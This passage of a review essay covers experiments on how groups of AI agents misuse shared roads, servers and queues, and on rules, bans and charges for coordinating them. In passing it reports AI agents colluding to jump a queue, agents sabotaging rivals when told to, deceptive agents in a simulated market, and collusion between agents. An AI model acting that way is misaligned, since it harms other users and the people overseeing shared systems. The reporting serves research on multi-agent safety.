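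Employers can cause the same problem for applicants. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires did not rise. Many of the extra advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and jobseekers wasted time applying.

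## Experiments with AI agents that share roads and servers

Experiments with AI agents can directly test the effect of adding an option, but only the first of the road and server experiments described here changes the agents' options. The others change what the agents know, how much capacity they share or how sophisticated they are. They are still relevant because they show that a group of agents can use its options badly even when no agent gains from the bad outcome.

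### Adding a route

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, repeated the main laboratory study of the Braess paradox with 18 AI agents in place of 18 people. Each agent was a copy of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Some groups played 40 rounds on a network with two routes, and others played 40 rounds with three. In equilibrium, each agent loses 300 points per trip with two routes and 360 with three.

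A language model has no memory of earlier rounds, so someone has to tell it what happened. Goodyear and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this. Agents received either a full transcript, including their own earlier replies, or a summary. They learned everyone's routes or only their own. They also learned either their payoff or their regret, which is how much more they would have earned on the best route given what the others did. The average number of agents on the harmful new route was:

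| What agents learned about earlier rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes and own payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own route and own payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes and own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own route and own regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The average in the human experiment was 14.8. Agents with the same information as those players (everyone's routes and their own payoff) used the new route much less.

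Regret probably had a strong effect because it nearly reveals which route is best for an individual agent. Suppose six agents take each route. An agent on an old route loses 330 points and would have lost 250 on the new one, so it learns that its regret is 80. Agents on the new route learn that their regret is zero. An agent that sees only its payoff learns nothing about the routes it didn't take.

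Goodyear and colleagues also read the agents' written reasoning and describe their findings as anecdotal. Agents with full transcripts often reacted only to the latest round. Agents that saw everyone's routes tried to predict what the others would do next, but then sometimes followed the crowd they had meant to avoid.

Low use of the new route was therefore not a sign of cooperation. In the two-route game, where the agents should split evenly, only about 15% of those with full transcripts took the quieter route in an average round. With a split that uneven, the average agent loses at least 344 points per trip, not much less than the 360 each agent loses when all 18 take the harmful route. Agents with summaries generally did much better than those with full transcripts when there were two routes and somewhat worse when there were three, so adding the third route hurt them more.

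Simple learning programs also tend to take the new route. Goodyear and colleagues ran two of them on the same network. One adjusts its choices using the payoff that every route would have given, and the other uses only the payoff from the route it took. On average, 13.9 of the 18 players took the new route with the first program and 13.8 with the second, slightly fewer than in the human groups.

Other learning programs may not settle down. In 2025, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax studied Q-learning in games like the Braess network. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each option's value and usually picks the option with the highest estimate. Depending on their settings, groups of Q-learners either stayed near the equilibrium or cycled, jumping towards the better outcome and then sliding back. But if each designer picks the settings that are best for their own program, much as each driver picks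 the route that is best for them, the programs do little better than the equilibrium.

GPT-4o is a fairly old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the wording of the history. That wouldn't protect them from the paradox, because a better reasoner should find the dominant route sooner.

### One sentence of warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, kept the roads the same and changed the information. Fifty agents, all running the same small OpenAI model, chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road with n agents on it takes

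20 + 80 × n/50 minutes.

Every trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road. The even split is an equilibrium and gives the lowest possible average trip time.

Each agent knew its own recent trips. Depending on the condition, all the agents also received one of three daily messages, or none:

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
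| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

With no message, nearly every agent switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. About 96% of the agents given the warning stayed on one road, leaving the other almost empty. On a day when 47 agents used one road and 3 used the other, the crowded road took 95 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have needed 26. The agents still kept to the crowded road even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

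This is not a Braess effect, because the group had not reached an equilibrium. Almost every agent had a much quicker road available and didn't take it. Falling short of equilibrium reduced the agents' loss in the three-route game, but in this game it caused all of it.

Ezaki and colleagues think that the agents crowded together because they all ran the same model and read the same sentence. This is consistent with their other tests, in which they varied how many agents in a group of 20 they warned and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes when they warned nobody, 65 when they warned five agents, 80 when they warned 15, and 95 when they warned all 20. Warning a few agents helped because agents who saw the travel times tended to overfill the quicker road, while the warned agents avoided it.

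The warning had a much weaker effect on two other models, adding about 3 minutes to the average trip for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the original model reason before answering cut its average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even when they received only the tip, and their trips averaged 92 minutes. Every prompt in the study told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

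### Who bore the cost in mixed groups

People playing the same game spread out across the roads. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants and put them in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times, and the other six saw the tip with the warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes with either message, the same as if everyone had chosen by coin toss. With the same two messages, groups of 20 AI agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the game. These differences could explain why traffic stayed balanced, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

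Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The agents almost never took the road named in the tip. People took it on 65% of days when they played with five agents and on 91% when they played with 15. This kept the average trip in mixed groups well below the 96 minutes of the all-agent groups. But people got most of the benefit, and with 15 agents in the group, an agent's trip took nearly twice as long as a person's.

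If each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have borne these delays and had good reason to stop using the agents. A person among 15 agents travelled for 44 minutes while the agents took 80, so a client would probably have saved time by making the choice themselves, even if no other client did. By contrast, a driver in the Braess network can't save time by changing route if nobody else does.

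The gap between people and agents is fairly strong evidence because both were in the same groups on the same days. Groups with different numbers of agents are harder to compare because the researchers recruited these groups at different times and changed some procedures after seeing early results. People also earned more money for shorter trips, while the agents only had instructions to keep their trips short.

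### A server that came back

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a server failed and then recovered. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six jobs a round, but the status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed Server A as down after it had recovered.

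The agents could use A again after it recovered, but they had to discover this. In one test, the researchers first sent every job to B and then let the remaining agents choose. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna made 1,152 choices without ever trying A. When the researchers added a short description of how A might recover and a more detailed status report, Haiku's agents tried A 99% of the time and Luna's 58%.

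Next, the researchers showed all the agents a record of a job that had succeeded at A. Nine jobs remained with one round left, and the servers could finish eight, six at A and two at B. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent that answered chose A, which finished six jobs while B sat idle. With all nine agents at A, each had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job, but an agent that went to B instead would have been certain to finish. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 on average.

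These agents had identical instructions and could not see one another's choices. If nine such agents each pick A with the same probability, they do best when that probability is about 74%, finishing 7.4 jobs on average. Identical agents therefore can't count on finishing all eight jobs, but they can average more than six.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others they all got different ones. The average number of jobs finished was:

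| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

Overall, agents chose A almost equally often whether they had the same number or different ones. Different numbers helped because they led agents in the same group to make different choices. In another test, Sol's agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. The method didn't work for Haiku, whose agents always chose A, or for Luna, whose agents almost always did.

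Crowding wastes capacity only when jobs run out of time or space. With six jobs left instead of nine, A could finish them all, and if there was an extra round, the jobs that A turned away could go through in the next round. Haiku and Luna lost nothing in either case.

A's recovery itself did not harm the agents. They finished six jobs in the last round even though they all crowded onto A, and they could have finished only two if A had stayed down. The added server would do harm only if agents left a better one for it. For example, if A could process only one job and all nine agents went there, they would finish one job instead of the two B could handle.

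Evidence that A was working could more easily do harm. When A could process only three jobs after recovering, showing Luna's agents the record of A's success cut the average number of finished jobs from 4.7 to 3.8. This resembles the informational Braess paradox, except that Luna's agents did not reach an equilibrium as the drivers do, because many agents could have done better by choosing B.

### Smarter agents and scarcer resources

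Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that whether more sophisticated agents are better at avoiding crowding depends on how much of the resource there is. In his experiment, seven agents share a resource that can serve between one and six of them at a time. Each round, an agent either tries to use it or holds back. If the resource can serve everyone who tries, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If too many try, the points are reversed.

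Johnson compared agents at five levels of sophistication. Agents at the lowest level decided whether to use the resource by flipping a coin, weighted so that the average number who tried to use it equaled its capacity. Higher levels added learning from rewards, a mixture of different language models, and a rule that let similar agents form groups. The coin-flipping agents overloaded the resource least often when it could serve less than about half the agents, while the most sophisticated agents hardly ever overloaded it when it could serve more than about 60% of them. Johnson found a similar crossover, near one half, with 11 and 15 agents.

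He attributes the crossover to group size. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one left over. When all three agents in a group try to use a resource at once, they overload it if it can serve only two, but not if it can serve four.

The comparison favours the coin flips when the resource is scarce, because Johnson weights them using the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents don't know. The sophisticated agents have the advantage when capacity is plentiful, because overload counts only excess demand, not unused places. If the resource can serve five of the seven agents, coin flips send an average of five and overload it in about 36% of rounds. The agents that formed groups sent only three or four on average at high capacities, so they avoided overload partly by leaving places unused.

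The agents were also much simpler than the word "intelligence" suggests. Their language models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each one read a string of digits giving past demand and predicted the next digit. Separate software turned the prediction into a chance of trying and applied the rule for forming groups. Johnson argues that small models like these are realistic for cheap devices without a reliable internet connection. He may be right, but his results are a poor guide to how agents that can read the rules and reason about them would behave.

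In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models that were given the rules, the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models overloaded it in 53.8%, and choosing by coin flip would overload it in about 31%.

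This is weak evidence that larger models do worse. Mori and Johnson caution that their runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities they gave the agents. They report no margins of error for the two figures. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three with room for one, overload ranged from 25% when all the agents were told to be cautious to 89% when all were optimists.

Coin flips are also a questionable standard for agents whose goal is to earn points. If all four players try with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when each tries about 65% of the time, because trying and holding back then earn the same points on average. At that rate, they overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. To bring this down to the 31% expected from coin flips, each agent would have to hold back more often than its own payoff justifies. The smaller models came close to 57%,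 and only the larger models overloaded the resource much more often. Much of the overload could therefore come from the incentives in the game.

### Paying to jump the queue

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that more closely resembles adding an option. Several agents need computing time, and only some of it is cheap. An agent can pay a fee to guarantee its place in the queue. The researchers vary this fee, and setting it high enough has the same effect as removing the option.

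Two agents sometimes moved each other forward while the rest waited, without being told to work together. The agents left behind could get slower service or have work they couldn't finish. Huang and colleagues report more generally that telling agents to behave fairly often didn't stop this kind of behaviour when the agents still gained from it.

Not everyone lost in this case, since the agents at the front gained. But the option could hurt everyone if all the agents paid for priority, because the order of the queue would stay the same and each agent would lose the fee. To test for this, researchers would need to record how much work each agent finished and how much it paid, with and without the option.

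Huang and colleagues treat congestion from agents that compete too hard for a shared resource as a separate risk. The distinction is useful because agents can overload a server even when none of them can buy a better place.

### Tools, messages and open-ended actions

In the road and server experiments, an agent picks from two or three options each round. Commercial agents can now search the web, write programs, send messages and sometimes spend money. None of these experiments tests what happens when a whole group gains such an ability.

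In theory, messages should help agents choosing between two identical roads, because they can agree on who takes which and none would gain by breaking the agreement. Messages should help less in the three-route Braess game, where each agent would gain by breaking an agreement to avoid the new route. A test that used only one of these games could easily give a misleading estimate of how much messages help.

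Some tools could make crowding worse. Suppose a new tool lets agents send the recovered server ten copies of the same request, and the server picks requests at random. The first agent to use the tool gets a much better chance of a place. If all nine use it, their chances return to what they were before, but the server has to sort through ten times as many requests. If that slows the server down, all nine agents are worse off than they were without the tool.

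Open-ended actions are harder to study because nobody can list them in advance. An agent that loses one tool may find another way to do the same thing, just as fishers who couldn't build longer boats built wider ones. Removing one tool might then make no difference, even if the competition it allowed was harmful.

Researchers could still learn a good deal by comparing results on a fixed task when no agent, one agent, or every agent has an extra tool. If the single agent gains from the tool but all agents do worse when everyone has it, they face the same problem as the drivers with permits for the Braess shortcut. Without the single-agent condition, a drop in everyone's results could just as well come from agents misunderstanding the tool or all rushing to the same server.

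## Limiting what AI agents may do as a means of coordination

If an option harms everyone who has it, taking it away from everyone should undo the harm. Closing the Braess shortcut would cut every trip from 80 minutes to 65, even if drivers still cared only about their own travel time. Developers and website owners can often remove an option from AI agents more easily than a city can close a road, because they decide which tools and commands an agent can use.

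Limiting what agents may do in order to coordinate them is an older idea than language models. In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots and let members of the department program them separately. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered how such robots could stay out of each other's way. A single programmer could plan all their movements, but would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Robots about to collide could instead negotiate, but in a crowded building they might have to do so at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right would prevent head-on collisions without negotiation.

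A social law, as Shoham and Tennenholtz use the term, is a rule that forbids robots from taking certain actions in certain situations. Each programmer can rely on everyone else's robots to obey it.

A law that prevents every collision can still make trips needlessly long. Suppose robots on a square grid must all follow one loop that passes through every square. They never collide, but a robot headed for the square just behind it has to go almost all the way round, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100-by-100 grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed a better law for robots that can see the squares next to them. It turns some rows and columns into one-way streets and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. They proved that this law also prevents collisions. On a large grid with n squares along each side and relatively few robots, a trip that would take t steps with no other robots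 around takes about t + 2n steps under this law, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long.

A stricter law makes robots more predictable to one another, but it leaves each robot fewer ways to reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz look for laws that let every robot get from any important state to any other, whatever the others lawfully do. Finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so probably no fast method works in every case, as with choosing which roads to close. But designers have to solve the problem only once, and some good laws, such as keeping right, are easy to guess.

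Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, points out that obeying a law may be irrational for some agents when different people design them. A programmer has little reason to break a law that robots must drive on the right, since a robot on the left risks a crash, but a driver who ignores a ban on the Braess shortcut saves 25 minutes. A law is stable only if neither of two agents can guarantee itself a higher payoff by breaking it while the other obeys. In hold and grab, a ban on grabbing is unstable because it guarantees each player 3, while a player who breaks it gets 5.

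Some games have no stable law. But a law that permits several actions can be stable where an agreement on exact actions would not be. An agent that doesn't know which permitted action the other will choose can't be sure that it will gain by cheating.

### Finding one rule for every agent

Oesterle and Sharon, in *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, describe a way to compute which actions to ban. Their restricted game has the same players and payoffs as the original but allows only some of the actions, the same ones for every player. They judge a restriction by the players' total payoff in the worst equilibrium of the restricted game, since whoever sets the rules can't choose which equilibrium the agents reach.

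Oesterle and Sharon's algorithm first finds the worst equilibrium when every action is allowed. A ban that leaves all of that equilibrium's actions available can't help, because the equilibrium would remain, as Bade and colleagues also showed. The algorithm therefore creates a separate restriction for each action in the equilibrium, banning that action and those close to it. It then finds the worst equilibrium under each restriction and bans more actions in the same way, until none remain. Finally, it picks the restriction that gave the best result. Oesterle and Sharon prove that no restriction can do better if every restricted game has an equilibrium and the algorithm bans a small enough set of actions at each step.

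They illustrate the idea with a two-player version of the Braess network, in which a and c stand for the old routes and b for the new one:

| | Bob plays a | Bob plays b | Bob plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays a** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann plays b** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Ann plays c** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Option b is dominant, so both players choose it and get 1 each. If a rule bans b for both, they can take different old routes and get 2 each. Separate rules for each player could raise the total from 4 to 5, but only if one player gets all 5.

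The ban helps only if the players take different routes. If each picks an old route by coin toss, they choose the same route half the time and average 1 each, as they did before the ban. Tossing coins is also an equilibrium, but Oesterle and Sharon leave out equilibria in which players randomise. Besides a ban, identical AI agents may therefore need a way to make different choices, such as the different numbers that spread agents across two servers.

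Oesterle and Sharon also tested games in which each player picks a number from a range. In one, two players divide their traffic between an old route and the new one, and the algorithm came close to the best restriction the researchers had worked out by hand. In one setting of this game, the best restriction forbids nearly all use of the new route and raises the players' total payoff only from 32 to 34.

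### When the restriction is a cartel

The algorithm's other test was a Cournot game, a standard model of competition in which sellers decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose there are two sellers, the price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If one sells q units, the other earns the most by selling (120 − q)/2. In equilibrium, each sells 40 at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. If a rule caps output at 30 each, both sell 30, the price rises to 60, and each earns 1,800. This 12.5% gain matches the improvement the algorithm found.

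Buyers have the opposite interest. Their gain is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay:

| | No rule | At most 30 each | At least 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Each seller earns | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Buyers gain | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| Total for sellers and buyers | 6,400 | 5,400 | 7,000 |

The cap earns the sellers 400 more in total and costs the buyers 1,400. Oesterle and Sharon write that improving every player's payoff "makes a very strong case for using such restrictions", but the buyers aren't players in their game. The algorithm would work equally well with a measure of welfare that included buyers, and would then favour rules that make the sellers produce more.

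The least restrictive ban that Oesterle and Sharon derive forbids only outputs between 30 and 60. Under this ban, a seller whose rival sells 30 earns 1,800 by selling either 30 or 60, but selling 60 cuts the rival's earnings to 900. This makes the arrangement fragile for the sellers, a problem that a simple cap on output avoids.

Drivers bear most of the delay on a road network themselves, so a rule that shortens all their trips is usually good. But when agents set prices or bid for contracts, their customers may pay more if a rule stops the agents from competing.

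### Instructions that leave no owner worse off

Owners can also agree to limit the agents that act for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) considers owners who trust their delegates' judgement but can't predict what the delegates will do. A safe Pareto improvement is a set of new instructions that is certain to leave every owner at least as well off as letting the delegates play the original game.

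In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's delegate decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the country choosing the row.

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
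| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so delegates left to themselves will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each.

Suppose the countries instead tell their delegates not to raise an army, and to treat two conflicting demands as if they were still worth −3 to each side. The delegates then face the same payoffs as in the armed game, so they should demand or yield as they would have with armies. If one demands and the other yields, the countries still get 2 and 0, and if both yield they get 1 each. But if both demand, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Neither country has to know how often this would happen. If each delegate demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each country's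 average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

The method requires the pretence that a clash brings a loss of 3. Without armies, a delegate that used its country's real payoffs would always demand, because it would get 1 instead of 0 if the rival demanded and 2 instead of 1 if the rival yielded. Both countries would then get 1, and a country whose rival would have yielded in the original game would be worse off than before. The method therefore depends on delegates that act on the values in their instructions and ignore what their owners really want.

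Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. This is easier to arrange with software. An owner can submit a program that cooperates only if the other owner's program is identical, and two such programs will cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. But each owner must be able to read the other's program and be sure that this program will be the one that runs.

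Sometimes one owner can solve the problem alone by restricting their own agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource managed by one of them. If the other robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the manager no longer has to guard the resource, and both owners can gain. The option to steal did harm by undermining that commitment, as the option to retreat does for the army with a bridge behind it.

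### Charges, recommendations and written rules

Charging for a harmful option can work as well as banning it. In hold and grab, any fee above 2 for grabbing makes holding the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players then hold and nobody pays. Unlike a ban, a fee still lets an agent with an unusually urgent job use the option, just as the right toll keeps 500 drivers on the Braess shortcut.

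*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same principle to learning agents. Each agent reports how much it values the possible outcomes. A central program then chooses the joint action with the highest total value, and each agent pays for the loss it causes the others. Oesterle and Sharon object that charges may require large amounts of real money. Charges may also require treating agents differently, which is impossible if the system can't tell them apart.

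Charges may not need to be exact, though. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, proposes a method that estimates suitable payments, then uses them to steer an agent that is still learning. In his simulations, even coarse incentives corrected inefficient behaviour.

Recommendations change neither the options nor the payoffs. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) simulated 100 to 900 Q-learners on a Braess network. A trip takes 2 units of time if everyone uses the new link and 1.5 if they split between the old routes. Before each choice, a recommender sends every learner a signal. The learners don't have to follow it, but they keep a separate estimate of each route's value for each signal. The recommender can therefore influence which route a learner takes and what it learns from the trip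 by choosing which signal to send.

Well-chosen signals brought the learners close to the best average time, and having more signals to choose from helped. Random signals did worse than none. But the recommender has an unrealistic advantage because it can see every learner's estimates. It also works partly by misleading the learners into thinking the new link is worse than it is. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that learners that reliably find their own best route could not be steered this way, and those are the learners most likely to end up in the bad equilibrium.

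Agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other for using a harmful option, but in large groups they often cannot tell who cheated. Developers can also write rules into the agents' instructions. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave such rules to six language-model agents in two teams. The teams gathered materials for building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so agents had a reason to attack or rob their rivals. The researchers scored each group on its output, survivors and attacks. The highest possible score was 0.6, because the game always eliminated four of the six agents.

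Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249 on average. Kumar and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite the rules repeatedly, keeping the versions that scored best. The final version scored 0.556. There were no attacks under either set of rules. The improvement came from output, which rose from 30% of the target to 91%. The new rules required agents to deliver materials immediately, and communication fell from 62% of their actions to under 1%.

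These results are good evidence that specific instructions can help agents with the same rules coordinate, but they provide little evidence about agents whose owners would gain by writing different rules. Attacking remained possible throughout, and agents told to sabotage their opponents did so until no agents were left.

### What restrictions cost

A ban can do harm when conditions change. A barrier across the Braess shortcut helps at rush hour but lengthens every trip in light traffic.

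Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulate a market where some agents are honest and others deceive their partners. Strict governance combined a tax on deals, random audits and suspensions for agents with bad records. Total welfare was 40% lower under these rules than without them (108.5 versus 181.4), while the average chance that an accepted deal was harmful stayed at 30%.

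This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of governance, because the strict market also had more dishonest agents and different payoffs. Aiersilan and Savitt ran better tests in which they started from the strict market and varied one rule at a time:

| Change | Welfare | Chance that an accepted deal is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rises from 0 to 30% | 136.2 to 72.4 | 29% to 31% |
| Audits rise from none to half of deals | 111.9 to 106.7 | 30% to 30% |
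| Suspensions go from lenient to strict | 147.0 to 108.5 | 33% to 30% |
| Suspensions go from strict to very strict | 108.5 to 38.2 | 30% to 33% |

Suspensions come closest to limiting what agents may do. Strict suspensions reduced harm slightly but cut total welfare by about a quarter. Very strict ones did not reduce harm and eliminated most of the remaining welfare.

In another test, making agents pay for all the harm they caused cut welfare from 262 to −68 without reducing harm. But these agents followed fixed scripts, so no charge could have changed their behavior. Welfare fell in exact proportion to the charge, as it would if the agents behaved the same way and nobody received the money. In a related simulation that also adjusted which deals to accept, harm fell by 34% and welfare more than doubled. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much agents that can adapt would lose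 under restrictions.

### Who can remove an option

Whoever removes an option has to know which one is causing the harm. Oesterle and Sharon's algorithm needs the players' payoffs in advance and can still need many calculations. For two sellers with a range of outputs only 10 units wide, it computed 912 equilibria. Developers may also mistake this harm for a training failure. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that when selfish learning agents do worse with more actions available, their training may have worked correctly and led them to a worse equilibrium, in which case better training would not help.

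A developer that limits only its own agents can hurt its customers. If one of two Cournot sellers caps its output at 30, its earnings fall from 1,600 to 1,350, while its uncapped rival sells 45 and earns 2,025. A navigation company with half the Braess drivers could shorten its users' trips by hiding the shortcut, but other drivers' trips would be even shorter, so its users would have reason to switch to another app.

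Developers could agree to limit their agents, but an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, and the Cournot cap shows why such laws exist. The owner of a shared resource is often better placed to set limits, because it can bind every user. For example, an exchange that switches to batch auctions changes the rules for every trading firm at once. Enforced rules also seem to work better than instructions in prompts. Aiersilan and Savitt cite 2026 research by Pierucci and colleagues, who found that enforced rules reduced collusion between AI agents substantially more.

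Companies already limit individual agents, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes files or spends money. These limits mainly protect users from their own agents' mistakes, and they vary between owners, so they don't remove an option from a whole population. Goodyear and colleagues came closest to testing such a removal with language models when they compared two-route and three-route networks. Their results suggest that closing the harmful route would help some agents much less than others, because agents that worked from full transcripts split badly between the two original routes.

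For agents that can write programs or use websites, a list of banned actions will miss some substitutes, just as rules on fishing gear do. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem but also rules out useful actions that nobody thought of. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) looks for laws that constrain agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their goals or abilities change. Ruling out useful actions conflicts with that aim.

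It may be easier to limit how much of a resource each agent gets, as catch shares do for fishing boats. If a server accepts only one request per agent in each round, an agent gains nothing by sending ten copies, whatever tool it uses to send them. But its owner could get around the limit by running ten agents, so the server would have to know who owns each agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems that would link agents to the people or companies responsible for them.
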